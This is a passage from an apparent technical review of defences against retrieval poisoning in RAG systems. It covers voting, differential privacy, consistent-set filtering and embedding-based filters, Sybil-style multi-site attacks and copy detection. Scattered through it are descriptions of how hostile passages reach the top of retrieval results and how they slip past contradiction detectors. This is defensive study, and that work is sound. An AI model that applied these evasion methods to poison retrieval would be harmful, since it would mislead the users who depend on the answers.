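Differential privacy's guarantee covers every question, including those on which honest passages are evenly split, while RobustRAG's covers only questions with a wide enough lead. But differential privacy limits only how much the probabilities change, so it can't show that an answer is correct.

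Koga and colleagues built a version of word-by-word voting. Their system gives each of 30 to 50 retrieved documents to a separate copy of the model, counts the copies' votes for the next token, adds noise to the counts and writes the token with the highest noisy count. Every token uses some of the budget, and ten tokens at ε = 1 each can add up to ε = 10. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, the system ran out of budget after writing "The Great Gatsby is a".

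An improved version saves budget by writing the token the model would choose without documents whenever enough copies agree with it. In tests on two sets of 100 questions, that version generally needed a total ε of about 10 to beat a model with no documents. At that level, the formal limit on a hostile document's effect is practically meaningless. The actual effect of one document may be much smaller than the limit allows. At ε = 10, an attack designed to detect whether a given medical conversation was in the collection did no better than guessing, but nobody tested the system with a hostile document.

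Koga and colleagues left out questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents, which favoured the method. With so few documents, replacing one would change the output too much for the method to work. Many questions about small companies or recent events would have fewer than 20 relevant documents.

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system closer to keyword voting. It answers the question separately from each of 80 retrieved documents and counts how many answers contain each word. It then checks for a gap of more than 2 between the count of the least common word it would keep and that of the next most common word. Replacing one document can raise one word's count by one and lower another's by one, so a gap above 2 means that no single document could change which words are kept. The same arithmetic protects a vote against an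 edited page. The system adds noise to the check because a precise result would reveal something about the documents. The model answers from the chosen words if the check passes and from memory if it fails.

Tang and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. On 100 items from Natural Questions, a small Llama 3.2 model scored 21.7 without retrieval, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, where a single document can raise an answer's probability from 5 percent to at most 13.6 percent, the models tended to score about the same as without retrieval, or lower. That setting therefore removed essentially all the benefit of retrieving 80 documents.

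Larger models may reduce this loss in performance. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters nearly matched ordinary RAG at ε = 3, but at that setting one document could in principle raise an answer's probability from 5 to 95 percent. With current methods, differential privacy can strictly limit a document's influence or keep retrieval useful, but published tests haven't shown it doing both at once.

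### What a certificate leaves out

RobustRAG's guarantee holds only if the number of hostile passages stays within an assumed limit, and the proof provides no way to check that assumption. If the limit is one and three of the top ten passages are hostile, the guarantee doesn't apply. Counting passages may also give an attacker more votes than the operator intended, because a single long page can supply several passages and one owner can be behind many pages. The vote also doesn't account for search rank, although top positions are usually harder for an attacker to capture.

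The proof treats a passage as honest if the attacker didn't write it, whether or not it is true. If the satirical article about eating rocks and its republished copy had both reached Google's model, they would have counted as two honest votes for a false answer. Voting also discards the only correct passage when several others repeat an old mistake. Certified accuracy accounts for such errors, since a question counts only if the final answer is right. But researchers can compute it only for test questions with known answers, not for a request such as a headphone recommendation, which has no agreed answer.

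Voting needs several reliable passages that answer the question, so it gives little protection in a data void. If one retrieved page ranks journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and the other nine lead the model to reply "I don't know", the false page's answer wins by one vote to none. Keyword voting gives the same result, because the threshold is 0.2 when only one passage answers, and a single vote exceeds it. An operator could require at least two supporting passages, but the system would refuse some questions that a single reliable page could have answered.

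The certificates also depend on the model giving the same output whenever it receives the same input. Xiang and colleagues ensured this by always choosing the most probable token. Commercial products often give different answers to the same question, so a guarantee for them would also have to cover that randomness.

Xiang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, splitting questions that need facts from several passages into simpler ones and voting on each. For example, the system could first establish who directed a film and then search for that person's birthplace. A certificate for the final answer would have to cover every step, because if a hostile passage changed the director's name, the system would then search for the wrong person's birthplace.

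## Choosing consistent sources and weighting them by reliability

Keyword voting loses much of the information in the passages. Shen and colleagues' ReliabilityRAG avoids this by giving the model whole passages. Like RobustRAG, it first has the model answer from each passage alone, but it uses those answers only to decide which passages to keep. The model then processes the kept passages together, as in ordinary RAG. Unlike equal-weight voting, ReliabilityRAG also favours passages that rank higher in the search results.

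### The largest set without a contradiction

The system works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone. The system drops any passage that leads to "I don't know".
2. A small language model trained to detect contradictions compares every pair of answers. The system links two passages if the detector puts the probability of a contradiction at 50 percent or more.
3. The system finds the largest set of passages in which no two are linked.
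4. The model answers the question from the passages in that set, joined into one input.

Mathematicians call this set a maximum independent set. Finding one can take impractically long when there are many passages, but with 20, a computer can check all 2²⁰ subsets (about a million) in milliseconds.

If two sets tie for largest, the system takes the one with the higher-ranked passages. In an example from Shen and colleagues, two of five retrieved passages are hostile. With the passages numbered by rank, the largest consistent sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The system keeps {1, 2, 3} because passage 3 ranks above passage 5.

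The tie also shows where the detector failed. Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, passages 1 to 3 lead to the answer Everest, and hostile passages 4 and 5 lead to Mount Fuji. The detector must have flagged a contradiction between passages 3 and 5, because otherwise {1, 2, 3, 5} would have been a larger consistent set. But it missed the contradictions between passage 5 and passages 1 and 2. The ranking made up for those two errors, but if the hostile passage had ranked third and the honest one fifth, the same rule would have kept the hostile one.

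ReliabilityRAG does not limit the influence of a hostile passage that gets into the chosen set. The model processes that passage alongside the honest ones, so a claim that the honest passages are out of date can again change the answer. ReliabilityRAG is therefore a filter, and its guarantee covers only how often a hostile passage gets through.

### What the theorem requires

The guarantee is easy to prove if the detector is perfect. Assume that honest passages never contradict one another, that every hostile passage contradicts every honest one, and that fewer than half of the passages are hostile. The honest passages then form a set with no contradictions. Any other set without contradictions that includes a hostile passage can't include an honest one, so it must be smaller. Since the system keeps the largest set without contradictions, it keeps exactly the honest passages.

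For a detector that makes mistakes, let k be the number of relevant passages, h the number of hostile ones and m = k − h the number of honest ones. Let ε₁ be the chance that the detector wrongly links two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a hostile one. The theorem requires that at most a fifth of the passages are hostile and that

ε₁ < μ / m

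ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ) × e × m)

Here e is about 2.718, and μ and δ are constants used in the proof, with μ between 0 and ½ and δ between 0 and 1. If these conditions hold and k is large enough, the chance that a hostile passage enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as k grows.

With 20 passages, 4 of them hostile, and μ = 0.25, the detector may wrongly link honest answers less than 0.25 / 16 = 1.6 percent of the time. It may miss hostile answers less than about 25 percent of the time, or even less if δ is well above zero.

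The detector that Shen and colleagues chose has a published accuracy of about 91 percent on standard test pairs and 70 percent on pairs written to fool such models. Its error rates are therefore about 9 and 30 percent, both above the limits. The comparison isn't exact, because the published tests also count confusing agreement with neutrality as an error, and that confusion does no harm here. But the gap between 9 and 1.6 percent is wide, and even with μ close to ½ the limit on false links rises only to about 3 percent.

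The proof also needs a large k to give a useful guarantee. With 20 passages, false links alone could cause failure with a probability of up to exp(−μ(m − 1)/6) = 0.54, so the proof doesn't guarantee success even half the time. Reducing this bound to 5 percent takes about 73 honest passages, and the proof then requires the detector to wrongly link honest answers at most 0.3 percent of the time. This limit falls as the number of passages grows, so any detector with a fixed error rate will eventually exceed it.

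The proof also treats the detector's errors as independent, which is doubtful because honest passages often lead to nearly identical answers. If the detector misses the contradiction between a hostile answer and one "Mount Everest", it will probably miss it when another passage gives the same answer. Shen and colleagues tested an attack that exploits such repeated errors. The hostile passage led the model to name both the right answer and a wrong one, which the detector rarely treats as contradicting the right answer alone. When ranked first of 50, the hostile passage reached the final set for 72 percent of questions, compared with 61 percent for an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually gave the single answer that the honest passages supported. A hostile passage that evaded the detector while supporting only a wrong answer would be more dangerous.

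Simulations suggest the method works better than the theorem guarantees. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random sets of links for each setting, with a false-link rate of 5 percent and a missed-contradiction rate of 20 or 40 percent. The chance that a hostile passage entered a largest set stayed near zero until about 3 of 10 passages, or 7 of 20, were hostile. However, the simulated errors were also independent.

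The assumption that honest passages agree limits the method to questions with one right answer. Honest reviews of headphones recommend different products, and the detector could link them all. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their system would favour the view that the highest-ranked passages support. Many passages also don't help, since only 19 to 31 percent of those in the Google results they used contained the correct answer word for word. That would be about four to six of 20 passages, and four hostile ones would then far exceed the theorem's limit of a fifth.

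### Results with ten passages

In the main experiments, one of the ten passages contained injected instructions, and it came either first or last. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, as percentages for the two question sets and as a score out of 100 for biographies.

| Questions and position of the hostile passage | Ordinary RAG | Keyword voting | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no attack | 77 | 71 | 76 |
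| RealtimeQA, first | 49 | 68 | 70 |
| RealtimeQA, tenth | 64 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions, no attack | 67 | 60 | 66 |
| Natural Questions, first | 31 | 58 | 60 |
| Natural Questions, tenth | 41 | 59 | 65 |
| Biographies, no attack | 81 | 61 | 80 |
| Biographies, first | 66 | 60 | 78 |
| Biographies, tenth | 10 | 61 | 79 |

Choosing passages barely reduced performance when there was no attack, and its biographies were nearly as good as ordinary RAG's. When the hostile passage came first, its advantage over voting on short answers was two points, well within the margin of error of about 4 points for the 500 Natural Questions items and 9 for the 100 RealtimeQA items. The method is also quick, typically taking 0.6 seconds per answer with Mistral, compared with 0.2 for ordinary RAG.

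Mistral showed the opposite pattern on RealtimeQA. Its accuracy was 68 percent when the hostile passage came first and 60 percent when it came last. Shen and colleagues suspect that Mistral gives more weight to the end of its input. If so, a hostile passage that got through the filter had more influence on the answer when it came last, as one would expect when nothing caps that influence.

When the researchers randomized the contradiction detector's verdicts by reversing each with a probability of one half, Mistral still answered 51 to 55 percent of RealtimeQA questions correctly under attack. With ordinary RAG, it answered 49 percent correctly when the hostile passage came first and 12 percent when it came last. Some of the protection must therefore come from something other than detecting contradictions. Part of it probably comes from the way random links also force the system to discard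 passages, with ties going against those at the bottom.

The method also did well against several hostile passages. When four of the ten passages were hostile, Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52 percent, compared with 26 percent for voting. But this test favoured ReliabilityRAG, since the four hostile passages were ranked lowest. The researchers had also replaced every passage that lacked the right answer with a reworded copy of one that contained it.

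### Agreement among groups of embeddings

PRA-RAG, from Tan and colleagues, looks for agreement among passages without having the model answer from each one. By default, it retrieves eight passages and forms every possible group of three, 56 in all. It joins the three embeddings in each group into one long vector and measures the angles between these vectors. It then chooses the most central group, the one whose vector has more than half of all the groups within the smallest angle. It averages the three embeddings in that group, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and the model answers from this average instead of from text. For closed models such as GPT-5-mini, which don't accept embeddings, a Llama model first turns the average back into text.

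The method depends on most groups being free of hostile passages. For h hostile passages among K, in groups of n, the condition is

C(K − h, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. One hostile passage in eight leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, which is a majority. Two leave only 20. The default guarantee therefore covers a single hostile passage, whereas a simple vote can survive two if the other six passages agree.

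Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far hostile passages can turn the central group's vector, but the limit is loose. In their attack tests, it averaged 69 to 89 degrees with Mistral and reached 134 degrees with Vicuna, another small open model. Two vectors at 90 degrees have no similarity by this measure. The theorem also doesn't cover the averaging that follows or the answer itself.

Proving that the chosen group is clean would also require assuming that every group with a hostile passage lies clearly outside the cluster of clean groups. According to the study's main text, the method doesn't need this separation, but the assumption appears in the appendix, where it is described as necessary for selecting clean passages. In practice, the method can work even when its guarantee doesn't apply. With 4 of 20 passages hostile, just under half of the groups of three are clean, yet attacks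 on Mistral succeeded at most 2 percent of the time.

### Agreement among shifts in an encoder

RAGSentinel, from Quan and colleagues, compares how passages change an encoder's representation of the question. The encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors, is separate from the model that writes the answer. It processes the question alone and then with each passage, and the difference between the two vectors is that passage's shift. RAGSentinel subtracts the average shift from each shift to remove what the passages share because they are on the same topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts. Like the median of the thermometer readings, this point stays near the uncorrupted shifts as long as fewer than half are corrupt.

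The system scores each passage by how far its vector's direction differs from the median's and from its nearest neighbours'. It removes the outliers and gives the model at most half of the passages (five of ten).

Under the theorem, the model will receive exactly five passages, all honest, if three main conditions hold: fewer than half of the retrieved passages are hostile, the honest shifts form a tight cluster, and every hostile shift is far from every honest one. The cluster must be very tight. Suppose one retrieved passage in ten is hostile, and its shift is a distance D from the average honest shift. After the system subtracts the overall average, the honest average lies D/10 from zero. That distance must be more than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two honest shifts, so all the honest shifts must be less than 0.08 × D apart. Search results usually include some irrelevant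 pages, so their honest shifts are unlikely to be that close together.

One of the study's examples, a question about the age for withdrawing money from a retirement account, doesn't meet the conditions. One hostile passage scored 1.84, closer to the consensus than two honest passages at 1.92 and 1.95, but the filter still removed both hostile passages. In another example, about which network broadcast an episode of a sitcom, the passage closest to the consensus described an educational video about teenage love, so a passage can evidently be geometrically close to the consensus without being relevant to the question.

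Attacks can succeed even when most of the retrieved passages are honest. Averaged over three question sets, they succeeded 6 percent of the time with one hostile passage in ten, 12 percent with two, 22 percent with three and 36 percent with four. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who wrote 50 drafts and chose the one that best evaded a particular part of the filter. None of these attacks succeeded more than 11 percent of the time, but the attackers could only select from finished drafts. The researchers leave open what would happen if an attacker could query the defender's encoder while writing.

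### Comparison with voting

Both studies compared their own systems with RobustRAG's keyword voting on the same questions, with one PoisonedRAG text among eight or ten passages. The table shows the results for Mistral in percent.

| System and questions | Accuracy with voting | Attack success with voting | Accuracy with the system | Attack success with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRA-RAG, Natural Questions | 66 | 9 | 62 | 1 |
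| PRA-RAG, MS MARCO | 66 | 12 | 63 | 1 |
| PRA-RAG, HotpotQA | 56 | 24 | 37 | 3 |
| RAGSentinel, Natural Questions | 69 | 11 | 63 | 4 |
| RAGSentinel, MS MARCO | 87 | 3 | 77 | 5 |
| RAGSentinel, HotpotQA | 57 | 30 | 63 | 9 |

The new systems usually gave the attacker's answer less often than voting did, but voting was more accurate in five of the six comparisons. On HotpotQA, PRA-RAG avoided almost every false answer but gave the right one only 37 percent of the time. The new systems did better with other models. PRA-RAG was more accurate than voting on all three datasets with Vicuna, and so was RAGSentinel with Qwen, although the differences were sometimes tiny. Both systems were also faster than voting. Tan and colleagues measured about 6 seconds per answer for PRA-RAG, less than a quarter of the time for voting, and Quan and colleagues measured about 1 second for RAGSentinel, roughly a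 third of the time for voting.

These results make the new systems attractive filters, but neither they nor ReliabilityRAG has a proof as strong as RobustRAG's, which holds no matter what a hostile passage contains. All three also rely on agreement between sources, and copies of a single claim can be mistaken for independent agreement.

### Weighted sampling

Checking every subset of passages becomes impractical when a system retrieves 50 or more, so Shen and colleagues instead draw small random samples, favouring passages they consider more reliable. In their tests, they drew 20 pairs of passages, and the model answered from each pair. The system then treated each pair as a single passage, linked pairs whose answers contradicted each other and kept the largest set of pairs with no contradictions.

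The researchers had no separate measure of reliability, so they used rank. They drew the passage at rank i with probability proportional to 0.9^(i−1). With 50 passages, the top one has a 10 percent chance on each draw, the 25th 0.8 percent and the last 0.06 percent. Over all 40 draws, the chance of entering at least one pair is 99 percent for the top passage, 28 percent for the 25th and 2 percent for the last.

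The guarantee depends on the total weight of the hostile passages, not on how many there are. If that weight is η, a pair is free of hostile passages with probability (1 − η)². As long as this is more than ½, the chance that fewer than half of T pairs are clean is at most

exp(−2T × ((1 − η)² − ½)²)

With a hostile weight of 10 percent and 20 rounds, 81 percent of pairs should be clean, and the formula gives 2.1 percent. Shen and colleagues describe the remaining 97.9 percent as the minimum probability of a robust answer, but this is true only if the contradiction step never fails, because their theorem multiplies that figure by the chance that the step works.

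In tests with Mistral on RealtimeQA, a hostile passage reached the final set for 61 percent of questions when it ranked first, 12 percent when it ranked 25th, and 0.8 percent when it ranked last. The attack success rate fell from about 22 percent when the passage ranked first to about 1 percent when it ranked last. Voting gave roughly the same result wherever the hostile passage ranked, and it resisted the attack better than source selection did when that passage ranked first.

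GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern on the trivia questions in TriviaQA when the hostile passage contained a false claim. Weighted sampling was right 60 percent of the time when that passage came first and 75 percent when it came 25th or 50th. Voting was right between 63 and 64 percent of the time in all three positions.

### Whether search rank deserves trust

Xiang and colleagues do not use rank or timestamps as evidence because attackers can manipulate both. Their proof allows for a malicious passage at any rank. Shen and colleagues reply that search engine developers have worked for more than two decades to make rankings resistant to spam, so an attacker will find it much harder to get a passage ranked first than tenth.

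The two positions are close, because RobustRAG also relies on search engines. Xiang and colleagues assume one hostile passage in ten, and justify this partly by calling the search engine trusted. They trust it to keep most hostile pages out of the results, but not to rank a hostile page below the honest ones.

There is good evidence that ordinary web search resists newcomers. For example, the self-hosted WordPress posts that Liu and colleagues tested drew no citations. Shen and colleagues cite a 2004 method that starts from a small set of human-vetted pages, passes trust along their links and demotes sites far from them. A spammer can't get a link from a vetted page just by writing better text.

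Good evidence also shows that attackers can get their texts to the top of the search results. Embedding search ranks a text by its own wording, which the attacker controls, and PoisonedRAG's texts took nearly all the retrieved places. On the open web, the planted text in the Cornell attack benefited from a high rank that was due to other people's writing, and Thomas Germain's hot-dog article had almost no competition.

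ReliabilityRAG's experiments can't settle the dispute over whether attackers are mostly confined to the lower ranks, because the researchers chose where to put the hostile passage. They also re-sorted Google's results by relevance with a reranker, because the search extracts were often cut off. The experiments do show how much rank helps if attackers are mostly confined to the lower ranks.

Rank therefore seems to be reasonable evidence against a new page on a subject that many established sites cover. It is weak evidence in a data void, for a page that strangers can edit, and in a company database that ranks files by embeddings. Shen and colleagues suggest other signals for collections outside web search, such as citation counts and authors' reputations for academic papers. These would be harder to fake with wording alone, but they give little indication of whether someone has tampered with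 a particular text.

### A looser cap for trusted sources

Even an accurate measure of reliability has a cost. Suppose a system processes ten passages separately and averages the probabilities, as in the earlier Everest example, but gives each passage its own weight. The influence cap for each passage is then its weight:

cap on passage i = wᵢ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀ = 1

Equal weights cap every passage at 10 percentage points. If each weight is 0.9 times the one above it, the top passage's cap rises to 15 points and the last one's falls to 6. If each weight is half the one above it, the top passage's cap is 50 points and the last one's is 0.1. The caps always add up to 100 points, so lowering one raises at least one other, and equal weights give the lowest possible maximum. Shen and colleagues propose a weighted average of this kind for RobustRAG's word-by-word voting, but they didn't test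 it.

Weighting can still reduce the average harm. Suppose an attacker controls the first passage in 2 percent of searches and the tenth in 8 percent, never both at once. With equal weights, the attacker can shift answers by at most 1 percentage point, averaged over all searches. With the 0.9 weights, that maximum falls to about 0.8 points. But when the attacker controls the first passage, the possible shift is about 1.5 times as large as under equal weights.

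In a vote, the same change can reverse the result. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for a medical question, and one comes from a national health service whose vote counts five times. The other nine split 4–5 against the correct answer. If the health service's page is accurate, the correct answer ties 5–5 with equal votes and wins 9–5 with the extra weight. Now suppose the other nine split 6–3 in favour of the correct answer, but someone has hacked the health service's page to support the wrong one. The correct answer still wins 6–4 with equal votes, but loses 6–8 with the extra weight.

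Weighted sampling makes a similar trade-off on a larger scale. When each sample contains two passages, its guarantee holds only if hostile passages carry less than about 29 percent of the total weight. With the weights that Shen and colleagues used for 50 passages, the 38 lowest-weighted passages together carry about 28 percent. The guarantee would still hold if all 38 were hostile, given a perfect contradiction step and enough rounds. But the top four carry 35 percent, so the guarantee would fail if those four were hostile.

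An operator can limit the damage by capping the weight of any one source. In the medical example, with a cap of two votes, the health service would turn the 4–5 split into a 6–5 win for the correct answer. A hacked page would narrow the 6–3 split to 6–5, so the correct answer would still win.

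## What counts as one source

How well a cap of two votes per source works depends on how the operator defines a source. The voting systems described so far count passages, because retrievers return passages. But ten passages can come from ten people, from one person, or from ten people who are all repeating the same other person. An operator could apply the cap to any of five units, and each fails in at least one case.

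| Unit | What the operator must know | A case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Nothing beyond the search results | One long page supplies four of the ten passages |
| Page | The page's address | One website makes the same claim on four pages |
| Website | The domain name | One owner runs four websites |
| Owner | Who controls each website | Fifty newspapers print one news agency's report |
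| Origin of the claim | Where each publisher got the claim | Honest people repeat a rumour without saying where they heard it |

Rumours were already a problem for ordinary web search. In 2009, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues gave examples of false stories that had spread across many websites, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs (*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*). Most people who passed on such stories presumably believed them.

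Both broad and narrow definitions of a source can be exploited. If all of Reddit counts as one source, thousands of unrelated people share one vote, and a single hostile comment in the retrieved threads can change it, but if each Reddit account counts separately, a person with four accounts gets four votes.

Professions that weigh evidence tend to count the origins of a claim. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) point out in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that newsrooms that require two sources for a story mean independent sources, not two publications. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), medical reviewers count studies instead of the articles that report them. Software that answers a question in seconds usually has much less information than they do about where a claim came from.

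### One owner with four websites

Suppose a system names the highest mountain by taking a vote among ten passages, one of which is hostile. The other nine split 6–3 for Everest over K2, so the hostile passage can only narrow the vote to 6–4, and Everest still wins.

Now suppose the attacker owns four websites and gets a passage from each into the top ten. The three extra passages push out three honest ones. If two of those named Everest and one named K2, the remaining honest votes favor Everest 4–2, and the attacker's four votes give K2 a 6–4 win. The proof behind the vote is still correct, but it covers only one hostile passage, and there were four. Averaging has the same problem, because each passage's influence is capped separately and the influence of all four adds up.

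The operator can restore the guarantee by putting all of an owner's passages in one voting group. The model then reads the attacker's four passages together and gives one answer, so there are seven votes and Everest wins 4–3. The guarantee now covers one hostile owner instead of one hostile passage.

Grouping doesn't bring back the three honest passages that the attacker pushed out. If all three had named Everest, the honest votes would have split 3–3, and the attacker's single vote would have decided the result. Applying the limit earlier would be better, by giving each owner one place in the top ten and filling the freed places from further down the ranking.

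Both methods require the operator to know who owns each site, and a single error can change the result. If the operator fails to link one of the attacker's four websites to the others, the attacker gets two votes and K2 ties Everest 4–4. If the operator wrongly adds an honest Everest site to the attacker's group, Everest loses that vote and the result is a 3–3 tie. An attacker might therefore gain by making honest sites look like part of the same network.

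### Cheap identities

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities. Majority voting is a typical target, according to *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), because the attacker can easily create enough identities to outnumber the honest voters. On the web, these identities might be Reddit accounts or newly registered domains, which cost very little.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises the main theoretical results. Douceur showed that, under realistic assumptions, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities. Cheng and Friedman proved that a reputation system can't be immune to these attacks if it treats all participants symmetrically, though some asymmetric systems are. Giving each website one vote is a symmetric rule. In support of search rankings, Shen and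 colleagues cite a method that is asymmetric because it starts with a few pages vetted by people and passes trust along links from them.

*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) surveys three kinds of defence: certified identities, tests that make each identity use up resources, and analysis of social networks. The web has rough equivalents of all three. Public records sometimes show who owns a website, getting a page to rank takes work, and links between sites resemble a social network. But all three put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick found the same disadvantage in systems where pseudonyms are easy to create, because participants have to distrust anyone new.

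Ownership records can help only once someone has linked the websites involved. Researchers have linked the Pravda network's 150 or so websites, so an operator could now count them as one source. Before then, a cap per website would have let them count as up to 150 sources.

### What ten related sources are worth

Sources can also be partly independent. For example, two newspapers might print the same agency report, and one might also interview a witness. Together, they provide more evidence than a single source but less than two fully independent ones.

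Statisticians handle this with an effective number of sources. If n sources are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the formula to Clemen and Winkler (1985). With ten sources and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred such sources count as about 1.98 independent ones. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, because averaging removes only the errors that sources don't share. If a factory calibrates all its thermometers against the same faulty instrument, averaging the readings of more of them won't remove the error they share.

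*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula is exact for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve with the same spread, but most claims on the web aren't estimates of this kind. Shao and colleagues calculated how much three agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source should count if each is right 65 percent of the time. The table compares their values with the formula's.

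| Correlation between reports | Formula | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The formula is a good approximation here, though it slightly overstates the evidence. Finding the correlation is harder, because nobody publishes how often two websites make the same mistakes.

Bara measured the effect of ignoring the correlation. A small language model read a short invented memo and estimated a company's revenue, up to 32 times per memo. Bara then combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true figure 95 percent of the time. The range contained it 94 percent of the time with one estimate but only 26 percent with 32, because it had shrunk as though the estimates came from 32 separate memos. When 16 estimates did come from 16 different memos, the range contained the true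 figure 93 percent of the time.

The model also tended to repeat its own misreadings. Bara's estimates imply an overall correlation of about 0.81, which makes 32 readings of one memo worth about 1.2 independent reports. Voting systems such as RobustRAG can also repeat a misreading across passages, since one model reads them all. This doesn't affect the limit on how much a hostile passage can change the answer, but it makes agreement among honest passages weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reports.

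An instruction to count each source once can also make a model's answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave this instruction to several models, along with full details of how the reports were related. When the reports from a source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. With it, both followed the rule and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the instruction when errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. Counting each source once is therefore sensible for reprints, but not for reports by journalists who work separately for the same newspaper.

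### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

The text of two reports can't show whether one copied the other. Suppose two reports agree on a claim that was as likely to be true as false beforehand, and each report is right 70 percent of the time. If the second is a copy, the claim is 70 percent likely to be true. If the reports are independent, the probability is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84 percent. Bara uses this example to prove that no rule given only the reports and their accuracy can be right in both cases.

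A longer record of what two sources have published makes it easier to tell whether one copied the other. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed detecting copying from shared errors. Two good reference books agree on most facts because both are right, so their agreement is weak evidence of copying. But there are many ways to get a birth date wrong, so if two books give the same wrong date, the error probably has a common origin.

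A simplified example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose each source is wrong 20 percent of the time, there are ten equally likely wrong answers to each question, and a copier copies 80 percent of its entries. The chance that two sources give the same wrong answer is

- **independent sources:** 0.2² / 10 = 0.004
- **one copies the other:** 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.161

One shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2 and a disagreement divides them by 5.

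To use this method, a system has to know which answers are wrong, which in turn depends on which sources it trusts. Dong and colleagues handle this by alternating between estimating the facts and assessing the sources. The system first guesses the facts, then estimates each source's accuracy and which sources copied which, gives copied votes less weight, and estimates the facts again. Estimating facts and source reliability together is known as truth discovery.

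The method works best for sources with many comparable entries, such as bookshop listings or flight times. A new website with a single page has no record to compare. Popular myths also cause problems because people who never copied one another can share the same mistake, which breaks the method's assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely.

Recent work on news articles compares the texts themselves. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for passages that nearly matched an article from another outlet. They found a match for 18.9 percent. The true share is probably higher, because their sample contained only about 28 percent of the full collection and the matches for many articles must have been missing.

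They also labelled 150 of the matching pairs by hand, with help from an AI assistant, and found 123 real cases of dependence. In 52 of these, both articles carried the same agency story. In another 40, the outlets had the same owner, and 22 were other syndicated material. Most of the rest reproduced the same press release. A cap per owner would therefore have applied to only about a third of the dependent pairs.

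This kind of detector does not catch rewording. It found 92 percent of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and final third, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues then measured how many of the later article's names, numbers and dates were missing from the earlier one, expecting a separate reporter to add some. This caught 91 percent of the language model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17 percent of articles in which human journalists had reworked the same source, because the journalists usually added details.

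Similarity can be a misleading sign that web pages should count as one source, because honest pages also resemble one another when they describe the same facts. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) simulated hospitals jointly training a medical model and tested a defence that ignores participants whose contributions are nearly identical. The defence worked perfectly against identical fake hospitals, even when they were 60 percent of the participants. But when each fake hospital added random noise, the fakes became less alike than the real hospitals, which resembled one another because their patients' data followed the same medical patterns.

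### Copies across several databases

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a planted text is in more than one database. They compared systems with one poisoned database, two databases with one poisoned, and two databases with both poisoned. They ran each of these three arrangements with every combination of two question sets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, two models and four ways of cutting documents into passages, for a total of 432 combinations.

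On average, poisoning the second database raised the attack success rate by 6.2 percentage points and lowered the share of correct answers by 6.6. Adding a second database lowered attack success by 4.4 points and raised correct answers by 6.0. By these averages, poisoning both of two databases succeeds only about 2 points more often than poisoning a system's only database.

These effects are modest. Switching from one model to the other changed attack success by 17 points, and replacing keyword search with a retriever that follows links between documents changed it by 14.

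The second database contained the same documents as the first, so it added no independent evidence. It apparently helped by giving the system extra copies of honest passages, just as poisoning both databases gave it extra copies of false ones. A second database with separately gathered evidence might help more, but the experiment didn't include one.

Compared with retrieving two passages, retrieving three raised the chance that a planted text reached the model by 4.2 percentage points, and retrieving five raised it by 9.2. The effect on answers was smaller on average, presumably because retrieving more passages also brings in genuine ones. Retrieving more passages is most useful when a vote or a cap per source then limits how much each one can change the answer.

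### Spreading results across websites

Google Search generally shows no more than two pages from one website among its top results, though it makes exceptions for pages it judges especially relevant. It usually counts subdomains as part of the main site. The rule stops one website from filling the first page, but two hostile pages are already too many for a voting method designed to tolerate one hostile passage. Someone with four websites could in principle take eight of the top ten places. If the rule applies to each search separately, it would also do little to protect research agents, because their searches often return the same pages.

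RAG systems often use a different rule, maximal marginal relevance, which favours passages that differ from those already chosen. A typical version scores each candidate as

score = λ × (match with the question) − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to a chosen passage)

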